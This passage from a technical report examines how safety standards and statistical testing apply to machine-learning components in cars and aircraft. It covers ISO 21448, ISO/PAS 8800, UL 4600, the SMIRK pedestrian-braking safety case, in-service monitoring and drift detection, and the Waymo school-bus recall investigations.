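At the error rates of current networks, a developer can test for such shared mistakes quite easily. Suppose each network misidentifies 2% of signs. In a test on 3,000 signs, both networks should be wrong on about one sign if their errors are independent, but on about 30 if the second network is wrong half the time when the first one is.

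Meeting the safety target is harder. In Pai's taxiing example, an aircraft passes two signs in a four-hour flight. If a shared mistake is a Major failure, with an allowance of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the two networks may share a mistake on at most one sign in 50,000. Even if their errors were fully independent, each network could misidentify no more than 0.45% of signs. Demonstrating the joint rate directly would require testing about 150,000 signs without a shared mistake.

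## Road vehicles: ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

In aviation, an authority agrees with an applicant on the evidence and approves the design before it enters service. Developers of learned components for cars, by contrast, put most of their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Three voluntary standards, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, describe how to build that argument. None of them appears to require a bound from learning theory. Developers who follow them rely on accident statistics, driving tests, simulated scenarios and test-set scores.

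### What each document governs

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and need no approval before selling them. In the EU, an authority approves each vehicle type under regulations separate from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. Following one of these three standards can help a developer persuade a regulator or court that it took proper care, but does not give it permission to sell the car.

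| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Established international standard | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Hazards from functions that work as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly Available Specification, December 2024 | Safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | US national standard, first published in 2020, current edition March 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision |

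ISO 26262 is the older standard on which the others build. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, and D is the most demanding, whereas in aviation A is. Engineers set the level based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. Aviation engineers set the initial level from severity alone.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members. By February 2026 it already had the status code for a document due for revision.

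### Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working or a program that crashes. A braking system can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if its neural network classifies a shadow as a pedestrian and stops the car on a motorway. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which it addresses as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard matters more for learned components because a wrong answer on an unfamiliar image is normal behavior for a network, not a malfunction.

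The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Test directly, and redesign if necessary | Search for them, and estimate how many remain |
| **Not hazardous** | Confirm that the system works | No action needed |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the ISO 21448 process. The developer first analyzes the risks and the conditions that could trigger them, then verifies that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios. In validation, the developer looks for unknown hazardous scenarios. Each one found becomes a known scenario and may lead to a design change. The developer stops when the remaining risk is acceptable.

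An unknown hazardous scenario is similar to what EASA calls a novelty, such as the solar panels that dazzle a runway detector. Unlike EASA, ISO 21448 includes an explicit step for estimating how likely such scenarios are, but the estimate is just as hard to make.

### From an accident rate to a validation target

To decide how much testing is enough, the developer starts with an accident rate that it considers acceptable, usually from statistics on human drivers. Not every dangerous action ends in an accident, so the system may act dangerously more often than that. The usual derivation is:

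A = R × P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(harm)

Here A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the allowable rate of dangerous actions. The three probabilities are the chances that someone is in a position to be hurt, that nobody prevents the collision, and that the collision causes the harm in question.

Suppose the dangerous action is unnecessary braking, and the developer accepts one injury from it per 100 million hours of driving. If another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting collisions cause an injury, then R is 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of driving without unnecessary braking. At an average of 50 kilometers per hour, that is 15 million kilometers.

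The three probabilities shorten the test by a factor of 1,000, so they need their own evidence. They also depend on how the system fails. If the network mostly brakes for shadows under bridges on busy motorways, a car will be close behind much more than 10% of the time.

A car developer has to choose the accepted rate and defend it. An aviation applicant has less freedom, because the authority publishes an allowable probability for each severity class.

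### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known mileage calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, gives the result for a test with no deaths and 95% confidence:

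n = ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

At 30 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 300 times the 10⁻⁹ that aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure condition.

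The 275-million-mile test shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Showing an improvement takes many more miles, because the developer has to distinguish two similar death rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and cars that were 20% safer about 44. Chance could easily move the second figure by six or seven, so such cars would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, they would need about 11 billion miles.

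The same paper quotes 5 billion miles from Volvo for a 50% improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, for 99.9%. These estimates are not comparable. The calculation that gives 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement would give only about half a billion for a 50% improvement. The paper also criticizes all three models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for tests with zero to ten fatal crashes.

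Developers can now drive some of these distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But a developer changes the software many times over such a distance. Miles driven by an old version count as evidence for the new one only if the developer can show that the new one is at least as safe.

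The figure of 1.09 covers motorways, country roads, old cars and drunk drivers. A taxi fleet that stays in a few sunny cities should have to match the death rate of drivers in those cities, which may be quite different. For the same reason, test images need to be weighted by how often each condition occurs.

A developer also starts with some evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes work on how much accident-free driving can add to a developer's existing confidence. Its author considers this more realistic than the RAND approach, because nobody would put an autonomous vehicle on the road without extensive precautions. The post also defends simple mileage calculations as a check on overoptimistic claims, since people still claim high levels of safety based on seriously inadequate evidence.

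### Shortening the test

Most miles are uneventful, so a developer can save a great deal of driving by testing only the difficult moments. In scenario-based testing, the developer divides driving into types of scenario, estimates how often each occurs per mile (f), and tests how often the car fails in it (p). The overall failure rate is

R = Σ fₛ pₛ + the contribution of unknown scenarios

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars once every 10,000 miles, and the developer accepts one failure of this kind per 100 million miles. The car is then allowed to fail in one of every 10,000 encounters. Testing whether it meets this limit takes 30,000 staged encounters without a failure, instead of 300 million miles of ordinary driving.

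This assumes the estimate of f is right. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as estimated, the developer needs ten times as many encounters. The staged encounters must also be a fair sample of real ones, including children, umbrellas and low sun. An engineer who varies only speed and distance is testing a much narrower scenario than the one the statistics describe.

The last term in the formula is the hardest to estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one estimate, which uses the number of scenario types that have appeared exactly once. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 20 such types, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 20 in 100,000. With one encounter per mile, the car would meet a new type about every 5,000 miles. Most new types will be harmless, but the estimate cannot identify which ones.

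Simulation lets testers repeat encounters cheaply and safely, but it provides no evidence about how often those encounters occur on real roads. Simulated tests are also reliable only if the car fails in the simulator whenever it would fail on the road, which is doubtful for camera systems. Borg and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that very similar scenarios can have considerably different results in two simulators, in which case at least one simulator does not match the road.

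Near misses, such as moments when a collision is less than a second away, are far more common than deaths. If human drivers had 10,000 near misses for every death, a developer could show a near-miss rate no worse than theirs in about 27,500 miles. This shorter test is evidence about deaths only if the machine has the same ratio of near misses to deaths. A person usually notices danger late and brakes hard, which produces a near miss. A network that fails to recognize a pedestrian may not brake at all, so it could have very few near misses and still kill more people than human drivers do.

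### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system inside a vehicle, much as the aviation documents cover a machine learning constituent. The developer starts with safety requirements from the analysis of the whole vehicle and refines them for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the other inputs to this step, including the definition of the input space and weaknesses found in operation. The developer then chooses a type of model, prepares the data, trains and verifies the model, and validates it inside the vehicle. After that, the developer applies measures for safe operation. The results of each phase become part of an assurance argument.

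ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to a rule on generalization in its treatment of "insufficiencies", which are weaknesses that can cause an unsafe output even when nothing is broken. If the system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developer has to identify that part and report it to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can then add another sensor or restrict the ODD. A detector that works in light fog but not in thick fog can still be acceptable if the rest of the vehicle compensates for its limits.

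Developers also have to analyze the data set as if it were a component that could fail. They look for gaps or errors, find the causes, and determine whether each one could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how reviewers check that each data requirement is clear, verifiable, and traceable to a requirement on the AI system. This is similar to EASA's data management and has the same limitation. Tracing shows why a developer collected images of snow, but not whether those images resemble the snow the car will drive in.

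### A road-sign detector as an example

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), from the British standards body, is the clearest public illustration. It follows a road-sign detector through one round of the life cycle.

The vehicle analysis limits the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this limit, Hawkins derives that the detector must find the stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 meters of it. A second requirement limits false detections, and a third allows a position error of at most 1.2 meters. Hawkins then combines all three into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across a range of weather, light and sign damage.

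As in Pai's taxiing example, a limit on errors per image can hide complete failures. A detector could reach 95% even if it never recognized 1 of every 20 stop signs. The combined score hides even more, because better positioning can offset missed signs. Hawkins accepts that the developer must justify the threshold against the three original requirements.

The data requirements are sensible but hard to meet. One requires samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damage, make 1,728 combinations. The example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, but even one image of each type in each combination would require about 74,000 images. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

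The images come from Germany, although the car is for British roads. Hawkins therefore removes German signs that do not exist in the UK and checks that the two cameras are comparable. But German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, and a check of sign types and image resolution would not reveal this difference.

The developer sets aside 20% of the images of each type for internal testing. Hawkins does not say that images of the same physical sign must stay together. A well-known public collection of German signs has almost the same number of images and types, and each sign in it appears in about 30 successive images. If the same is true here, the 52,000 images show only about 1,700 signs, and a random split would put images of most signs in both sets.

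For the final test, people outside the development team create a separate data set. They deliberately add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This works well for finding failures, but the developer would have to weight the results by condition to estimate the error rate on the road. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale, which gives the vehicle's engineers a usable limit.

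*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a larger gap. It argues that developers using ISO/PAS 8800 need vehicle-level risk limits already converted into error rates for the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but that those standards do not provide this conversion for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. Hawkins's example has the same gap, since it mentions a permissible number of missed signs without deriving one. Aviation has more published work on this conversion, but the taxiing example showed that the work is unfinished there too.

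### What UL 4600 covers

UL, the US safety organization formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, published UL 4600 for assessing the quality of safety cases for vehicles that operate with no human supervision. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, an engineer who worked on the standard, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL 4600 requires no driving test and sets no limit on the accident rate. How much risk society should accept is outside its scope (UL, 2023).

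The standard works largely through lists of "prompt elements", which are topics that the developer has to consider. The developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each one. The scope includes:

- inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, both for training and for testing
- wrong or misleading data from sensors
- simulation models that are imprecise or incomplete
- changes in the environment over the vehicle's life, such as new types of object or new behavior

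Under UL 4600, the safety case for a pedestrian detector needs more than a test score. It also has to explain why errors in the training and test data do not make the risk unacceptable. UL describes the standard's lists as incomplete and expects developers to add to them, so working through every item does not prove that a vehicle is safe.

Under UL 4600, a developer who excludes snow from the ODD must still cover unforecast snow in the safety case. In the standard's example, the car stops in its lane, and the developer presents evidence that this will happen rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable. An aviation applicant who excludes bad weather, as the LARD researchers did, also faces the question of what happens when the aircraft meets it unexpectedly.

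### No requirement for a learning-theory bound

The three documents differ from EASA's concept paper on this point. Under ISO 21448, the developer assesses the vehicle's behavior and the rate of hazardous events, so the calculation does not include the complexity of the model family. UL 4600 is technology-neutral, and UL describes it as covering the validation of machine learning without prescribing a design process. Requiring a formula would not suit that approach.

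ISO/PAS 8800 is the most likely place for a requirement for a generalization bound, because it deals directly with machine learning. But it leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Its table of contents has headings on quantitative targets, performance measures and thresholds, but none on generalization bounds. Hawkins's example restates some, but not all, of the document's requirements, and none of those it restates is for a learning-theory bound.

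A developer could still use a generalization bound as evidence under any of the three documents. As in aviation, only a test-set bound is useful in practice for a large network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found that its statistical methods apply to both learned and conventional components, though models that overfit need extra care.

Not requiring a confidence level does more harm than not requiring a bound. Hawkins's threshold of 0.90 includes no margin for chance variation, and the draft aviation standard ED-324 may have the same weakness.

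### The SMIRK safety case

Car makers rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues wrote one in 2022 for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and released the code, the data and the full argument. ISO 21448 was still in development at the time, and ISO/PAS 8800 did not exist. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS has six stages and 34 items of evidence.

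SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use it in a real car. If the radar detects an object ahead and a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, rejects images unlike the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and a few simple rules are met, the car brakes as hard as it can.

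The ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daylight at speeds up to 70 kilometers per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line.

The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. It set a much stricter limit on false detections than on misses because the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do nothing if it brakes for no reason. This reasoning resembles treating the pilot as a backup in aviation. The team took the 93% target for finding pedestrians from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted others from earlier research, rather than deriving the limits from an accepted accident rate.

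### Eight pedestrians in three data sets

The simulator had eight pedestrian models. The team ran each one through the same 616 movements across or along the road and divided the models among three data sets.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
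| Verification | Businesswoman, boy, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split is much better than a random one. No pedestrian in the verification set had appeared in training, and engineers from a different company ran the final test. The team also kept images from the same video together within the development data.

But every set shares the same road, light, camera and 616 movements, so the test covers only new people walking familiar paths in a familiar place. The 208,884 verification images would give a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality if they were independent, but they come from only three pedestrian models. Even if those three were a random sample of pedestrians and the detector had worked perfectly on all of them, it could still fail on up to 63% of other people, at 95% confidence.

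The team also compared the data with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the whole collection, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths. The 12.5% figure is misleading because the split put the only child in the verification set, leaving none in the training data.

### Results by requirement and by pedestrian

The table shows the verification results for the detector alone and with the autoencoder added.

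| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Images with a false detection, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

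On its own, the detector failed the third requirement. The team had set the confidence threshold to give 0.1% false detections on the development data, but the rate was 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data, which is a generalization gap. Cones and pyramids, which the detector had not seen in training, caused many of the errors. Some of the other errors were poorly drawn boxes around real pedestrians.

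The autoencoder reduced false detections by a factor of 14 but increased misses within 50 meters by a factor of almost 18.

The fourth row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but they compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3% without explaining the change.

The results for individual pedestrians are more worrying. Each group in the next table contains one model, because the verification set has only three.

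| Pedestrian | Missed images, detector alone | Missed images, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the misses for the boy happened more than 80 meters away, outside the range of the requirements, where he covers only a few pixels. But the autoencoder caused 2,546 additional misses of the road worker, all within 50 meters.

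Borg and colleagues label this group "males", but the development data included two men. The more likely cause of the rejection is his work clothes, which nobody in the development data wore. The autoencoder rejected an unfamiliar image, as its designers intended, but this was the wrong result for safety because the image showed a real pedestrian inside the ODD.

The three pedestrians made the same movements, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images within 50 meters. SMIRK therefore missed the road worker in about 9% of his images at that range, above the 7% limit. The average miss rate over all three pedestrians was 3.2%, so the requirement appeared to be met. The team checked the requirements separately for children, which it called the most troublesome group, but did not do so for the road worker and did not include him in its log of known errors.

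These counts do not determine how many encounters would have gone wrong. The 2,546 images could be about four from each of the road worker's 616 encounters, or 23 complete encounters. The second is more likely in operation, because SMIRK is designed to ignore an object for the rest of an encounter once the autoencoder has rejected it.

### Doubts that remained

The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a child, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. Four of the scenarios used the businessman from the training data, so they were not an independent test of the detector.

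In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 meters away. The car was traveling at 16 meters per second and hit her at 15.99. About a second passed before impact, and hard braking in that time should have slowed the car by several meters per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked at the first opportunity, but they do not explain why the car barely slowed.

They acknowledge other limits. The simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the detector never encountered the bins, animals and road signs that might confuse it on a real road. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all other objects share a simple spherical signature. The autoencoder was so unreliable at short range that the team switched it off for objects less than 10 meters away.

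The safety case is still valuable because outsiders can check it. Readers can see the problem with the road worker only because Borg and colleagues published results for each group. Daedalean's public report on its traffic detector does not allow a comparable check.

### Work since SMIRK

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer who found the problem with the road worker would have to report it to the vehicle's engineers as a known insufficiency. They could then retrain the network with more types of clothing or change the rule for rejected objects. A developer who looked only at averages would miss the problem and so would not report it.

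Public examples of ISO/PAS 8800 in use are still limited. Besides Hawkins's road-sign detector, there is a case study of a simpler system, a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 to this model, and considers the two standards sufficient because the system has no complex sensors. Like the fatigue model for aircraft wings, the battery model takes a few measured inputs, which are much easier to examine than a camera image.

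*PCICF* (2025) introduces a framework for identifying and classifying pedestrian road crossings, and cites both SMIRK and ISO/PAS 8800. SMIRK's 616 scripted movements could not show which crossing scenarios occur in real traffic, but work like this could help developers find out.

Producing the evidence still takes a lot of work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes data quality assessments, robustness tests and performance measurements under varied conditions as complex and resource-intensive, and reports that few tools exist to automate the work under AMLAS. SMIRK required a two-year project and 34 items of evidence to cover the case of one pedestrian on an empty road.

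## Monitoring after approval when conditions change

A test-set bound applies to an aircraft or car in service only while the mix of inputs stays the same as in the test. In the earlier example of a runway detector tested in four conditions, the average error was 1.77% for one airline and 3.6% for another with more haze, dusk and snow. A single airline's error could rise from the first figure to the second if it added northern airports or evening flights, even with the detector unchanged. Someone therefore has to keep checking after approval that the test evidence still fits the conditions in service, and decide what to do when it doesn't.

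### What can change

| Change | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | An airline adds winter evening flights | Statistics over many flights |
| The correct answer for the same input | Engineers strengthen a wing, so the same flight causes less fatigue | Comparison with correct answers |
| An input outside the ODD | Visibility falls below the stated limit | A check on that input |
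| An unfamiliar input inside the ODD | New solar panels reflect light near a runway | An out-of-distribution detector, or errors in service |

Equipment and people can also change the mix of inputs. A lens may get scratched, or pilots who have come to trust the guidance may start using it later in the evening.

The change in the wing example is the hardest to detect from inputs. A fatigue model would receive the same altitudes, speeds and fuel weights as before, so a monitor that checked only those inputs would detect no problem, even though every prediction was out of date.

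### What EASA asks applicants to monitor

Aircraft designers already have to collect and investigate reports of problems in service and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. If a condition is unsafe, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA adds objectives for learned components:

- **SA-02:** identify the data to record, so that the applicant can spot declining performance and check assumptions about the ODD.
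- **SA-03:** define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for those checks.
- **EXP-05:** give the system the ability to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06 and EXP-07:** do the same for the system's performance and its confidence in its outputs.
- **EXP-09:** record enough data to explain the system's behavior afterwards.

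EXP-05 combines two different tasks, checking individual images and checking their distribution. A single image is enough to tell whether that image is too dark, but checking the distribution takes data from many flights and is most naturally done on the ground.

EASA leaves the numbers in SA-03 to the applicant. Suppose a landing system gave wrong guidance on 2% of landings during approval. The applicant could review the results after every 500 landings and investigate if 17 or more had wrong guidance. If the error rate hadn't changed, about 3% of reviews would trigger an investigation. If it had doubled to 4%, each review would have a nearly 80% chance of triggering one. A fleet making 20,000 landings a year would have about one false alarm a year at the original error rate, which seems tolerable. For aircraft, EASA suggests that such reviews could fit within the process for certification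 maintenance requirements, which are mandatory periodic checks for hidden faults.

This works for landing guidance but not for a traffic detector, which leaves no record of the aircraft it missed.

EASA wants recordings for three purposes: the operator's own safety management, the applicant's continuous safety assessment and accident investigation. Only the last needs a crash-protected recorder. The recordings should allow engineers to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around any deviation, which takes a lot of storage when the inputs are camera images. Daedalean's landing camera, at three bytes per pixel, would produce about 20 gigabytes in a 90-second approach. Keeping only the images around an alarm would save storage but leave out errors that the monitor missed, so the applicant should also keep a random sample of ordinary approaches.

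When a monitor detects an input outside the constituent's operational design domain, EASA expects the constituent to have other functions that still deliver the intended behavior. If the input is outside the operating domain of the whole system, the function is no longer available, and the system needs alerts and procedures to keep the aircraft safe.

EASA's proposed rules keep the ban on learning in service. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Proposed Issue 03 also covers operations in which EASA expects that no human user may be present, so alerting the pilot would no longer be enough.

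### A brightness monitor and its false alarms

Cima and colleagues describe three simple measurements that a monitor can make on each image. Brightness is the average intensity, contrast is the standard deviation of the gray levels, and entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. Each should stay within a range that the developer sets based on the expected operating conditions. For traffic detection, the monitor can measure parts of the image separately, because another aircraft fills only a small part of it.

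They give no error rates for such a monitor, so the figures in this example are invented. A runway detector's ODD covers only daylight. On a scale from 0 to 255, the brightness of daytime approaches follows a bell curve with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 20. Dusk approaches average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The monitor measures brightness once per approach and raises an alarm if it is too low or too high.

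If the developer sets the limits to include 99% of daytime approaches, the lower limit is 68.5. About 71% of dusk approaches fall below it, so the monitor flags those and misses the rest. Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more dusk approaches. The table shows the results for 100,000 approaches if 100 of them are at dusk.

| False alarm rate by day | Lower limit | Dusk approaches caught | Dusk approaches missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
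|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.5 | 71 | 29 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 54.2 | 35 | 65 | 100 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 42.2 | 12 | 88 | 10 | 54% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

share real = s × d / ( s × d + (1 − s) × f )

where s is the share of approaches at dusk, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false alarm rate. At the first setting, 14 out of 15 alarms are false. A much better monitor would not change this by much. One that caught 99% of dusk approaches with the same 1% false alarm rate would still be wrong in 91% of its alarms, because daytime approaches outnumber dusk ones by 999 to 1.

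Pilots would soon learn to ignore such an alarm. If the monitor switched the guidance off instead, it would do so needlessly on one daytime approach in a hundred. That may be acceptable for a convenience feature, but not for a system that is supposed to take over when GPS fails.

The false alarm rate also has to be calculated per approach. A camera taking six images a second produces 540 images in 90 seconds. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99.6% of approaches would have at least one. Successive images are too alike for their false alarms to be independent, so the developer has to measure the real figure.

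In their audit catalog, Schweighofer and colleagues require developers to define the abnormal scenarios explicitly and collect test data from each. The developer sets the threshold on validation data, measures the detection rate on separate test data and provides a fallback for rejected inputs. This is good practice, but it only tests detection in scenarios that someone has thought of. A 71% detection rate at dusk doesn't show whether the detector would notice solar panels, which hardly affect the average brightness.

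### Learned detectors on driving and runway images

Learned detectors can pick up subtler differences, but they can also reject inputs they should accept. In SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, the autoencoder removed most of the false detections but also rejected many images of the road worker. Almost all the wrongly rejected images were of this one kind of pedestrian, which a false alarm rate would not show because it is an average.

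For runways the evidence is thinner, because Daedalean did not test its monitor on unfamiliar runways.

Cima and colleagues also warn against making the monitor too complex. They argue that once it is complex enough to recognize every fault, the developer could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main function. Switching to a fallback can also introduce new hazards.

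### Watching a whole fleet for drift

A fleet-level check compares a batch of recent images with the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues reduce the images to features, as a distribution discriminator does, and test each feature separately. With 50 independent features, each tested at the usual 5% level, at least one test would raise a false alarm 92% of the time. They therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a level of 0.1% for each of the 50 features.

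Learning theory also links the size of a shift to the possible change in error:

| R_before − R_after | ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The inequality holds for errors scored between 0 and 1.

For the two airlines, d is half the sum of the differences between their shares of each condition, or (25 + 10 + 11 + 4)/2 = 25 percentage points, assuming that images within each condition are alike. In theory, the error could therefore change by up to 25 points, but the actual change is 1.8. For images, d is also very hard to estimate. A measured shift is a reason to investigate, but it is a poor guide to how much worse the system has become.

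Some shifts are harmless. If an airline replaced hazy destinations with clear ones, the same alarm would go off even though the model's error rate fell. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend that, after an alarm, the developer check the model on a small, up-to-date set of labeled data. That check can also detect the effect of the strengthened wing, which the inequality does not cover because it assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same.

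### Indicators and reporting duties for road vehicles

UL 4600 ties monitoring to the safety case through "safety performance indicators". Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the claim is that a driverless car stays stopped for school buses, the indicator could be the share of encounters in which it moves too early, with a limit of one in 10,000. When the car exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody was hurt. This is better than waiting for accidents, which are too rare to give an early warning.

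ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar loop, in which weaknesses found in the field feed into the next round of safety requirements.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires the car to record when the system switches on or off and when it prompts the driver to take over. The manufacturer must report critical incidents to the approval authority. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, in force since 2022, also requires in-service reporting. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader automated driving regulation that includes in-service monitoring and reporting.

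In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order does not require them to report a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, cites a media report as the reason for the investigation. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened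 before.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. This fault appeared only when the existing features were combined with the new predictions.

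The fleet had driven its first 100 million miles on earlier software, so those miles could not reveal the fault. Neither the buses nor the law had changed. The fault may have been missed partly because a release prepared over the summer would encounter few school buses before the new school year.

Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 3.5 million miles of ordinary driving with the new software to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event before release. Citations undercount the events, so the required mileage is probably lower. Still, staged or replayed bus encounters would have tested the software with far less driving.

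Field monitoring worked fairly well at first. It identified an event on 22 September that had not led to a citation, and Waymo began installing a correction about six weeks later, on 5 November. The cars kept driving in the meantime. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off, and NHTSA asked whether it had.

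The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The car requested help when it needed it, as a good monitor should ensure, but the request didn't prevent the error because the assistant was wrong, so a safety case has to include the error rate of remote assistants.

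In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

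That reply is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. By the zero-failure rule, no violations in 30,000 independent encounters would show a rate below one in 10,000, while none in 300 would show only a rate below 1%. Schools were also closed for part of the period, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the violation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had told Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

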